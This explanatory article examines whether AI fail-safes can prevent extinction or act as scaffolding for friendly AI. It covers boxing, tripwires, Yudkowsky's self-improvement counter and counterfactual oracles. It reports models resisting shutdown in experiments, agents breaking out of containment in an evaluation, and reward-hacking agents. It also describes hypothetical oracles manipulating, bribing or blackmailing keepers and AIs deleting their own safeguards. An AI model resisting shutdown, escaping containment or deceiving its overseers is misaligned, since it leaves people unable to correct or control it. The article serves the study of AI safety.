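# Can fail-safe mechanisms prevent AI-caused extinction or serve as scaffolding for building a friendly AI?

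## What fail-safes are and the two jobs proposed for them

A fail-safe is a measure that stops, confines or softens a failure once it has begun. Lifts, trains and power tools all have them. Since the early 2000s, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have proposed fail-safes for it, such as off switches, sealed computing environments, automatic pauses and caps on how hard a system pursues its task. They fear that an AI with the wrong goals and enough ability to act on them could, at worst, cause human extinction. Some writers think fail-safes could prevent that by themselves. Others want them only to hold the risk down while researchers learn how to build an AI whose goals are good.

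### What ordinary fail-safes assume

The emergency stop is the simplest fail-safe. Someone sees a sleeve caught in a lathe, hits the red button, and the power goes off. This only works if a person notices the danger and can reach the button, so engineers also use the dead man's switch for cases where the operator can no longer act. The operator has to keep holding down a handle or pedal, and the machine stops when they let go. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States since 1982 has one, and the law requires the blades to stop within three seconds of release.

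Such devices sometimes fail. In 2003 a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, his slumped body kept the pedal down, and the train derailed. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm at intervals and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond.

Engineers could make that repair because a runaway train doesn't look for ways to keep the pedal pressed, and because people survive the accident, study it and fit something better. An AI that makes plans might look for ways around a safeguard if the safeguard would stop it from reaching its goal. Extinction would leave no one to study the failure and fix it.

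### Friendly AI, misalignment and superintelligence

A friendly AI, more recently called an aligned AI, is one whose goals reliably benefit people, however capable it becomes. The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, quotes his definition, which covers systems advanced enough to make real-world plans and requires that their actions help people and not harm them.

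A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI extinction risk, points out that this would include an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he says that arguments about catastrophe need a much stronger definition, for example that the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of humanity losing control of its future.

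Small misalignments are easy to produce. Developers often reward a system for a stand-in for what they want, and the system can earn the reward without doing what they want. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. People disagree about whether such errors scale up to catastrophe. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models grasp the limits people leave unstated, but weaker evidence about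 what an agent will do when it is working on a task instead of answering a question about one.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every task that matters. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most accounts define the idea only informally, but they report a more useful definition from Yudkowsky: intelligence is the ability to hit small targets in large search spaces. For example, very few of the possible arrangements of atoms make a working car, but engineers reliably find one of them.

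The same ability makes rules hard to enforce. A strong optimiser searches so many options that it finds some that obey the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. For example, powerboats have a kill cord, a lanyard that cuts the engine if the driver wearing it falls overboard, and the rule is that the cord must be attached whenever the engine is running. Some people find wearing it a nuisance and attach it to the boat instead, which satisfies the rule but leaves the engine running if they fall out. That loophole is easy to find, and a superintelligence could search far more widely for others. Most fail-safes amount to rules of this kind, such as stopping at a certain threshold or using only a certain channel. How quickly obeying a rule stops serving its purpose as optimisation gets stronger is partly a mathematical question, and the answer matters for proposals to limit how hard an AI optimises.

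### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

This matters mainly if the AI has a reason to get round its safeguards. The standard argument that it would have one is called instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals may all pursue them. An AI that has to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. An AI that has to make paperclips will make fewer if someone rewrites its goals, and more if it has extra money, computers and raw materials. So staying on, keeping its goals and gaining resources all look useful to an AI, whatever its final goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

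Critics have objected that this view makes AI too human. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that drive. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so AI can be intelligent without a drive to survive, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They added that even among animals, the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Maarten Boudry's essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) also criticizes the film image of a machine that refuses to let anyone turn it off.

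This seems right about instinct, but the convergence argument doesn't depend on one. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the usual answer that an agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what people asked of it, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. The coffee machine doesn't fear death, but it has to survive to fetch the coffee.

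Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the argument precisely enough to check. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent gives every outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards, and takes the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about what the agent ultimately values, Tarsney draws the utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and excludes no pattern of preferences. A subgoal is convergent if an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to pursue it.

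As a toy case, suppose shutdown leads to one certain outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the agent's goals are drawn at random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it does better by staying on is 3/4. With n outcomes available by staying on, the chance is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. But this calculation depends on the random draw, and developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Training that reliably put "shut down when asked" near the top of the agent's ranking would change the answer completely, so the argument applies to cases where developers fail to achieve this.

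Tarsney thinks there is some truth in convergence, but he proves that no convergent subgoal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, then, the theory makes no prediction unless we already know the agent's goals. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That is bad news for anyone planning to contain a superintelligence, though Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves.

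Thorstad is more doubtful. He argues that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that does seek some power may also stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity, as nearly all people do. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this argument to off switches. An existential catastrophe would wreck a great many final goals, so an AI that gave real weight to human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown when shutdown would prevent one.

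This argument works well against anyone who treats convergence as proof of doom, but it does less to show that fail-safes would hold. People install a fail-safe in case alignment fails, and an AI whose alignment has failed may not care about human welfare. Much therefore depends on how badly alignment fails, since a slightly misaligned AI might still let people correct it, while a badly misaligned one might not.

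The experiments so far are suggestive and rather narrow. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that a coming step would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other order. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the request clearer. Thorstad thinks that a single task with nothing harmful at stake is weak evidence about catastrophes, and that much of the resistance fades once instructions make clear what people want from the models.

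An incident from later in 2026 is harder to blame on unclear instructions. In August, researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated an OpenAI evaluation in which hundreds of AI agents broke out of their containment while working on tasks that had no legitimate solution. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that many of the agents' actions served to increase their general capabilities and freedom of action rather than to carry out a narrow plan for cheating. Nobody had given them those aims, so the incident is evidence that agents pursue convergent subgoals. It still falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, the step Thorstad doubts most.

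### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts the possible remedies into two classes. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection shapes the goals it acts on.

*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, describes the main kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, much as people do because of law and reputation. Stunting limits its abilities or the information it has. A tripwire tests the system, ideally without its knowledge, and shuts it down if it crosses some threshold. To shape its motivation, developers might write its goals out directly or give it deliberately modest ones. They might also have it work out what people would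 want on reflection, or start from a mind whose motives are already decent and make that mind more capable.

Other writers draw a similar distinction. Sotala and Yampolskiy separate external constraints on an AI's behaviour from safety that comes from its internal design, and Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* separates control over an AI's motivations from control over its options. Most fail-safes belong with capability control, but not all do. An off switch, for example, is far more useful on an AI whose motivations make it corrigible, meaning that it is willing to be corrected or shut down and does not resist or manipulate the people who do it.

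Bostrom holds that capability control is at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. One reason is that a perfectly isolated AI is safe but useless, and it could misuse any channel that makes it useful. Another is that the AI may be better at finding gaps in its limits than the people who set them. A third is that boxes and tripwires seem to "just stall a superintelligence", as *Superintelligence 13* puts it, so a careless project could overtake a careful one. The notes compare this to slowing down AI research, which helps for a while but doesn't solve the problem.

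According to the same notes, this might be too pessimistic, since an AI under control could be almost as useful as a friendly one, or could at least help people reach a more stable position. Sotala and Yampolskiy count confinement among the most promising measures for the medium term. For the long term, they look to human-like designs and to value learning, in which the AI works out what people value.

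### The prevention claim and the scaffolding claim

The prevention claim is that fail-safes could avert extinction even if nobody ever gets the AI's values right. Shermer came close to saying this in *Apocalypse AI*, a 2017 column, where he wrote that there is "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". His reasons were that no prediction of apocalypse has ever come true and that AI develops gradually. The first is weak, because nobody would be around to record a prediction of extinction that did come true. The second is a forecast and could be wrong. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, the science writer Brian Clegg made the more practical suggestion that people can pull the plug on an AI that misbehaves, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it.

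Fail-safes can prevent AI-caused extinction only if several conditions hold at once. Someone has to notice the danger while the safeguard still works, which is difficult if a misaligned AI has reason to behave well under observation. Either the fail-safe must work without human help, or there must be no hard takeoff, a jump from modest ability to superintelligence that is too fast for people to react to. (Sotala and Yampolskiy count even a rise to dominance over a few years as hard.) When the alarm goes off, people have to act on it rather than switch the system back on because a deadline is close. Every project that could build a dangerous AI needs a working safeguard, and all these conditions have to hold indefinitely as AI systems become more capable.

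The last condition matters because any fixed yearly risk, however small, adds up if nothing ever ends the exposure. If, for illustration, the world's fail-safes had a 1% chance each year of letting a catastrophe through, the chance of avoiding one would be about 90% over a decade (0.99 to the power of 10) and about 37% over a century. The real rate is unknown and unlikely to stay constant.

If sceptics about instrumental convergence are right that even AIs with poor goals seldom resist correction, then fairly ordinary switches and procedures, like those that keep trains safe, might be enough to prevent AI-caused extinction.

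The weaker claim is that fail-safes are useful as scaffolding, meaning temporary supports while a friendly AI is being built. They would need to hold only for some years, and only against the systems that exist during that time. This is the 90% case in the made-up figures above.

But the scaffolding claim also depends on several conditions. Researchers have to use the time that fail-safes provide to work on alignment, and they have to succeed before AI systems become too capable for the fail-safes to contain. The fail-safes also mustn't hinder that work. Developers learn very little about an AI's goals when it behaves well because it has no opportunity to do otherwise, and a few years without incidents could persuade people that its values are fine when nobody has really tested them. Eventually, someone also has to decide that an AI is friendly enough to run without fail-safes, which requires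 a way to tell a friendly AI from one that merely acts friendly, and fail-safes don't provide one.

A fail-safe could do either job without doing the other. If a box contained an AI for ten years and then failed, it would have failed as prevention, but it would have been good scaffolding if ten years was long enough to build a friendly AI. A box that held forever would prevent extinction, but it would bring a friendly AI no closer if nobody learned anything from it about how to give an AI good values.

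## A counter that pauses self-improvement

One of the earliest fail-safes designed as scaffolding counts the improvements an AI makes to itself and pauses self-improvement when too many accumulate without review. Yudkowsky (2001) proposed it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for what he called a seed AI, a system built to understand and rewrite its own code so that each improvement helps it make the next. The document, which is also the source of the previous section's definition of friendly AI, is mostly about how to give such a system good values. The counter is meant for the case where the system starts improving itself rapidly before that work is finished.

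### Why a takeoff might come too early

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, lasting weeks or perhaps only hours, and thought engineers should plan for one even if they didn't expect it. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes that half as many people will use it as expected, while the engineer designing it assumes ten times as many, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a forecaster may think it cautious to assume that AI will improve slowly and that someone can always pull the plug, but an engineer should assume neither.

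A takeoff becomes possible once the system has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, regardless of what it has learned about human values. If AI turns out to be hard to build, the problem gets worse, because computers will be more powerful by the time someone builds it. The takeoff could then begin while the system was still fairly crude, and it would go faster.

Yudkowsky believed that an unfriendly AI of greater than human ability would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if people kept it in a basement with no internet connection and only a text terminal. He asks the reader to take this as given, though anyone who favours confinement would dispute it. If he is right, the programmers have to finish their work on the AI's values before it surpasses human ability. He therefore suggested asking the AI to hold back for a while so that they could catch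 up, which he called a controlled ascent. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one.

He had in mind programs like Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and could alter its own code. One of its rules earned almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of whatever the other rules found, and Lenat eventually sealed off part of the code so that the program couldn't change it. Yudkowsky thought the risk of Eurisko taking off had been tiny, but it bothered him that nobody seemed to have considered it. The only safeguard when Lenat switched the program on was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. By contrast, physicists on the Manhattan Project had taken seriously a reported chance of three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and some of them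 wrote a paper with the calculations.

### How the counter works

Yudkowsky imagines a program rather like Eurisko that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. An improvement might be a new or refined rule of thumb, a better parameter setting or a discovery. In the simplest version of the safeguard, the program pages its programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours.

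A better version counts only the improvements that nobody has reviewed. The programmers have a switch or typed command that approves everything up to half an hour ago. A team that uses it at the end of each working day will never come near the limit. If the team goes on holiday for two weeks and the program continues at its normal pace, they return to about 14,000 unreviewed improvements, well short of the limit of 50,000. If the program speeds up to 10,000 an hour while the programmers are watching, and they see no reason to slow it down, they can keep pressing the switch and let it run.

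Yudkowsky also thought that an immediate shutdown was too drastic, because the alarm would nearly always be false. He preferred a series of steps. The last step is for an AI advanced enough to act on instructions about its own growth but not yet aware of all its code.

| Unreviewed improvements | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert. |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself but stays on, and calls the programmers. |
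| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down. |
| 51,050 | A hard-coded routine saves and shuts down the AI if it hasn't done so itself. |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for learning that continues automatically after the AI stops trying to improve. The hard-coded routine is separate because the two steps before it work only if the AI follows its instructions.

The program checks the count every time it makes an improvement, which takes very little computation. Checking once an hour would take even less, but the count could pass a threshold long before the next check. Suppose the program starts at its normal pace of about 42 improvements an hour, and the pace doubles at the end of every five minutes. After one hour it has made about 14,000 improvements, so an hourly check would not intervene, because the threshold for that is 50,000. By the next check the total is about 58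 million. A counter that checks every improvement would have intervened at 50,000, about nine minutes after the first hourly check. In this hypothetical case, the alert at 10,000 gives the programmers only about twelve minutes' warning, so the later steps have to work without the programmers.

The counter has everyday uses too. If a program is about to change substantially, its programmers would want to be there to watch. They may also want to pause it while they make complicated changes of their own. These uses matter for safety because people tend to disable alarms that only interrupt them, and they have less reason to disable one that helps with their work. Yudkowsky recommended the counter for every system that improves itself recursively, whether or not anyone meant it to become generally intelligent, because building the counter takes only ordinary programming.

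### What the counter misses

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift safeguard and acknowledged its gaps. It counts improvements but doesn't measure their effects, so it would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good ones. One change to how a program learns could easily matter more than thousands of adjustments to its settings. The counter would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. That threshold is fifty normal days' work, and there is no particular reason to think a takeoff needs that many steps.

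The counter also suits Eurisko better than it suits today's AI. Eurisko kept its rules as separate items that a program could count. A neural network learns through a great many small numerical adjustments throughout the system, and it would be hard to say which of them are improvements. AI companies worried about AI speeding up AI research have had to define their thresholds in other ways.

The programmers' review is also a limited safeguard. At 10,000 improvements an hour, the program makes nearly three every second, too many for any team to examine. When the programmers press the switch, they tell the AI roughly that they have been watching and it still looked OK. That is useful if a fault would show in the AI's behaviour, but Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the document that a cautious designer should assume an AI could hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried.

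After a shutdown, the programmers also have to work on the system's values without its help, and their saved copy may start improving itself again as soon as they restart it. A commercial project that had done only the minimum on values might have far too much left to do in the time available, which would depend partly on how the public reacted. Yudkowsky advised a project in this position to contact an expert at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that published his document, and said the expert should tell nobody else. Secrecy might prevent a panic, but it would also leave a handful of people to decide when to restart the system, with no one outside to check their judgement.

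Lastly, the AI may remove the counter. A capable AI that reads its own code will find a routine that serves none of its goals, and it might delete the routine, thinking it was a bug. It might also notice that something had shut it down for eight hours or switched off its self-improvement, and object. Yudkowsky concluded that once an AI passes a certain level of ability, a safeguard can survive only if the AI has a reason to want it.

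### How an AI could want a safeguard

In his design, the AI's only ultimate goal is friendliness, and it wants other things only as far as it expects them to lead to friendliness. It wants to improve itself because its programmers have told it that a more capable AI will do more good. To make it want the counter as well, they also give it the belief that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make it less friendly.

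The thresholds then become changes in what the AI wants. In Yudkowsky's example, an improvement that contributes to the AI's long-term growth might normally be worth +1,000 to it. Once 50,000 improvements have gone unreviewed, the next one is worth −100, so the AI stops. At 51,000 the value falls to −10,000, and the AI goes into stasis until its programmers arrive. Only further improvements lose their value, so the AI has no reason to undo the ones it has already made. An AI that understood the counter's purpose could also tell its programmers about improvements the counter had missed. This would partly make up for the weakness of counting, but only if the AI wanted the counter to work.

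Yudkowsky argues that an AI could accept limits on itself, even though instrumental convergence suggests that it would want to keep its goals and its freedom to act. He thinks people find this odd because they think about themselves in the first person. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", she takes him to mean that everyone should look out for themselves. An AI needn't interpret the statement that way. If we asked a young AI to assess another very like it, it would probably reply that the other is new and untested, so some safeguards would be sensible. If it then read its own code as impartially, it should reach the same conclusion about itself. Yudkowsky called this kind of agreement between an AI and its programmers unity of will.

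The AI also has to think the safeguard worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the AI's values have gone wrong, or will go wrong, let L be the harm that the safeguard would then prevent, and let c be what the safeguard costs if the values are fine. An AI that cares about the outcome should accept it when

pL > (1 − p)c.

With a 1% chance of a fault, a harm of 10,000 and a cost of 10, the left side is 100 and the right side is 9.9. Yudkowsky likewise says that a safeguard that slightly hampers a friendly AI is worth having if it greatly hampers an unfriendly one and the chance of a fault is significant.

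He applies the same reasoning to honesty. The AI has a rule never to hide its thoughts or actions from its programmers, because they can only correct faults they can see. Hiding might occasionally be right, for example if the programmers were about to damage the AI's values by mistake. But an AI with faulty values would be much more likely to conclude that it should hide something. If 1% of such AIs are faulty, and half of the faulty ones but only one in a thousand sound ones decide they should hide something, then about 83% of the AIs that decide this are faulty (0.005 out of 0.00599). These figures are made up, but the result holds over a wide range of them, provided sound AIs seldom have a good reason to hide.

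A sound AI can foresee that its judgement might later go bad and help its programmers guard against that. For instance, it might let them record its thoughts in readable form on storage it can't alter, so that any intention to hide something is recorded before the AI can act on it. Such a safeguard has to work whatever the later AI thinks of it. If it blocked only the deceptions that the later AI considered wrong, it would fail when the AI's judgement had gone bad, which is when it is needed. An AI that understood this argument would restore the safeguard if someone deleted it by accident.

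### Does this assume the good values it protects?

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI whose values have gone wrong probably won't care about these rules, and that one friendly enough to follow them may well not need them. Their main use is to let an AI that is sound today work with people to guard against the chance that it will go wrong later.

People make similar arrangements with each other. Someone who plans to drink at a party can give a friend their car keys when they arrive, because they know by midnight they may think they are fine to drive. This works if they arrive sober and the friend keeps the keys, but not if they arrive drunk and refuse to hand them over. Similarly, a cooperative safeguard protects against values that go bad after the programmers install it, but does little about values that were bad from the start.

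The argument isn't entirely circular, because an AI doesn't need perfect values to accept a safeguard. It needs to care about getting its values right, believe that its current ones might be wrong, and think that its programmers are for now better judges than it is. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats its goals as guesses about what friendliness is and the programmers' statements as evidence about what friendliness is. An AI like that could have many mistaken ideas about what is good for people and still let its programmers correct it. So cooperative safeguards make sense if giving an AI this attitude to its goals is much easier than giving it the right goals.

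But the attitude is a value, and an AI could lack it. An AI that wants only paperclips may understand that its makers wanted something else, and may even agree that it is seriously flawed by their standards. This gives it no reason to pause, because it doesn't care about their standards. Telling an AI that it might be flawed works only if it already wants to be what its makers were trying to build.

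In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that only a superintelligence could analyse what human minds have in common, which the full definition of friendliness in Yudkowsky's document requires. Until then, the AI would learn under values that its programmers chose, and the document set no rigorous standard for those values. Hibbard expected wealthy companies and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to choose values that served their own interests. When a defender replied that the proposal was about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. His criticism applies directly to the counter, which is meant for the period before superintelligence, when the AI defers to its programmers and its safety depends on their good intentions. Hibbard wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce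 rules, which Yudkowsky thought unworkable.

Yudkowsky later became less confident that anyone knew how to build such an AI. In his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*, he imagined an unfinished AI that knows it is unfinished and has a rule to shut down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI that stopped to reconsider would be using the same judgement that had just gone wrong. He thought this should be possible, but said he hadn't worked out the mathematics and that "for now it's only a dream". He also said that an ad hoc patch would not be enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Later research on corrigibility took up the mathematical problem.

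### The Bayesian Boundary

Even if the AI cooperates, the arrangement can't last. An AI that treats its programmers' words as evidence learns from them only what it couldn't have predicted. In information theory, a message that the receiver expected with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. The programmers' approval of a change therefore carries 1 bit if the AI thought approval was 50% likely, but only about 0.0014 bits if it was already 99.9% sure.

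Yudkowsky used the term Bayesian Boundary for the point at which the AI can predict everything its programmers would tell it, so that their input teaches it nothing new. (Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.) The AI could reach this point without being omniscient if it understood people in general, and its programmers in particular, well enough to keep track of the few hundred or few thousand interacting ideas that he thought would describe a human mind at a high level. He acknowledged that someone might firmly believe this is impossible, in which case there would be no boundary to worry about.

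Beyond the boundary, the outcome depends on whether the AI responds to the same reasons as its programmers. If they would have had a good reason to object to something, a friendly AI acts as though they had objected. An unfriendly AI could predict the objection just as accurately and carry on regardless. A switch would still cut the power even if the AI predicted when people would reach for it, but the prediction would give the AI time to prepare.

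An AI can't repair every mistake by knowing what the programmers would say, either. It might be able to doubt its goals but have no way to represent a fault in the system that handles them. It would then treat every correction as information about its goals, and the fault would remain. This is why Yudkowsky wanted programmers to deal with such faults while they could still change the AI from outside. He expected that most of the rules that make a young AI defer to people would stop applying beyond the boundary. That didn't worry him, because the rules guard against mistakes that a friendly superintelligence would no longer make.

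An AI might wrongly think it had already reached this point. Yudkowsky considered this unlikely to cause trouble, because an AI would lack the human tendency to overrate itself, and a rule to wait until it was sure would cover ordinary errors. That was a reasonable guess about a mind designed from scratch, but it seems less safe for an AI that learns from human writing or is rewarded for sounding confident, since it could easily pick up the same tendency.

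Yudkowsky also doubted that a friendly AI would agree to wait forever, or that it would keep accepting short delays if it decided that its programmers had merely lost their nerve, so controlled ascent could only be scaffolding.

### Yudkowsky's later view of 2001

By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned against the outlook behind the document. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had treated friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", because he wasn't certain that a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as paperclips. He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was writing, about a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without any intelligence behind it. Comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that a process can steer the future very powerfully towards any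 outcome, including worthless ones. He then concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, as far as the design made sense.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of his own decision to keep going. The Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI itself, and in 2001 he expected to lead the research once coding began. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he didn't say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of friendly AI, because at a gut level he didn't believe failure could happen. He had constructed careful arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He now thought the only thing that could have saved him was refusing to proceed until he knew the ground was safe.

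He doesn't mention the counter there, but the criticism applies to it. A project that plans to pause in an emergency can start building before it knows how to finish, and the plan may make starting feel safer than it is. Refusing to start also has risks. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under the essay that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and probably finish after someone else had built the first powerful AI.

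Yudkowsky had already written that he used to raise the worry about being overtaken, but had come to suspect that people who raise it find it easier to imagine losing the race than making the fatal mistake themselves. He may be right about their psychology, but a careless rival's AI would be just as dangerous as their own.

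## An AI confined to answering questions

Yudkowsky thought that keeping an unfriendly superintelligence in a basement and communicating with it only through a text terminal would protect nobody. Other researchers thought confinement deserved a more careful design. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions. People could ask it how to treat a disease or whether a bridge design is sound, and then decide what to do with the answer.

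### The oracle and its safeguards

An oracle looks safer than an AI that acts on its own, because a person decides whether to act on each answer. It also looks easier to build than a friendly AI, because it only has to answer accurately, so its makers don't have to specify everything people value. But instrumental convergence applies to oracles too. An AI with the goal of answering accurately could do better with more computers and data, or with keepers who ask easier questions.

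Most of the safeguards that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider are therefore forms of capability control. Engineers could run the oracle on isolated hardware with a single output channel. They could wipe its memory after each conversation so that it can't practise manipulating people, withhold information about the outside world, or set tripwires. Other safeguards would shape the oracle's motives so that it doesn't want to leave. All of these safeguards have gaps. For example, isolated hardware doesn't stop the oracle from manipulating people through its answers, and an oracle that knows little about the world can't answer many questions about it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

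### How an answer can do harm

Even an AI in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest that a clever oracle might, for example, pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. They then assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would get the oracle out, the oracle can find that answer, and getting out would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises its reward will give that answer whatever the question was.

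In informal role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002, one person played a boxed AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. The AI player succeeded surprisingly often. This shows that people can talk each other out of a firm resolution, but not how often trained staff would give in or how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

An oracle could also do harm even if it had no goal of escaping. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for accuracy may phrase its answers to make them come true. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins it, while a forecast that the bank is sound can keep savers calm, so either could turn out to be accurate. If the forecast of failure is more likely to come true, the oracle can expect more reward for making it.

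### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. People ask for a number that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer to a sealed system, which decides at random whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually people will. The system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then shows them the answer.
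4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. It waits for the real figure, compares the two, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If people are going to read the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero before they see it.

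The scoring has to make an honest answer the best one. One suitable score is minus the square of the error. Let p be the chance of an erasure, m the average profit the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer, and v the variance, a measure of how widely the profit might vary around m. If the oracle answers o, its expected reward is

−p[v + (m − o)²].

Nobody reads the answer in the cases that determine the oracle's reward, so the oracle can't change m or v and does best by answering m. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the copy with readers.

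Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scoring on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 with nobody reading the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. Once people read that, the company earns 7.8 (4.2 + 3.6), so the forecast is wrong by 1.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would answer 10.5, which would be exactly right, but only because the forecast itself would raise the profit to that figure (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

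In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on read ones. The network was far too simple to plan an escape, so the result is evidence that the scoring works, but not much evidence about safety.

People who use such an oracle have to work out how their reaction will change the result. This is fine for warnings. Someone who asks how many people a flood will kill wants the figure for a town that has had no warning, because they mean to evacuate it. But with a 1% chance of erasure, the system would discard one flood warning in a hundred unread and leave the town unwarned so that it could score the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning. No real warnings are lost, but the answers are only as accurate as the model.

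In the original design, erasures are also the oracle's only feedback. If an erasure happens 1% of the time, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get feedback a thousand times. Combining many questions in one erasure and adding up the scores helps, but a machine must still be able to score each one. People who ask whether a medical treatment works will get a useful answer only if they actually test the treatment whenever an erasure happens.

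In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles of this kind. The best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict what people would achieve if they did some difficult work themselves. For example, it might predict next year's most important research papers, so that people could read them now. This could save a great deal of time. But suppose that, in the world where nobody reads the prediction, an unfriendly AI takes over during the year. An accurate prediction might then consist of text which that AI wrote to manipulate its readers, even though the oracle itself has no such aim.

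Having several oracles also causes problems. If an erasure hides one oracle's answer and its owners ask another the same question, the first oracle may foresee this and predict a world that the second oracle's answer has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. A single team can follow that rule, but rival companies with their own oracles would have to coordinate their erasures.

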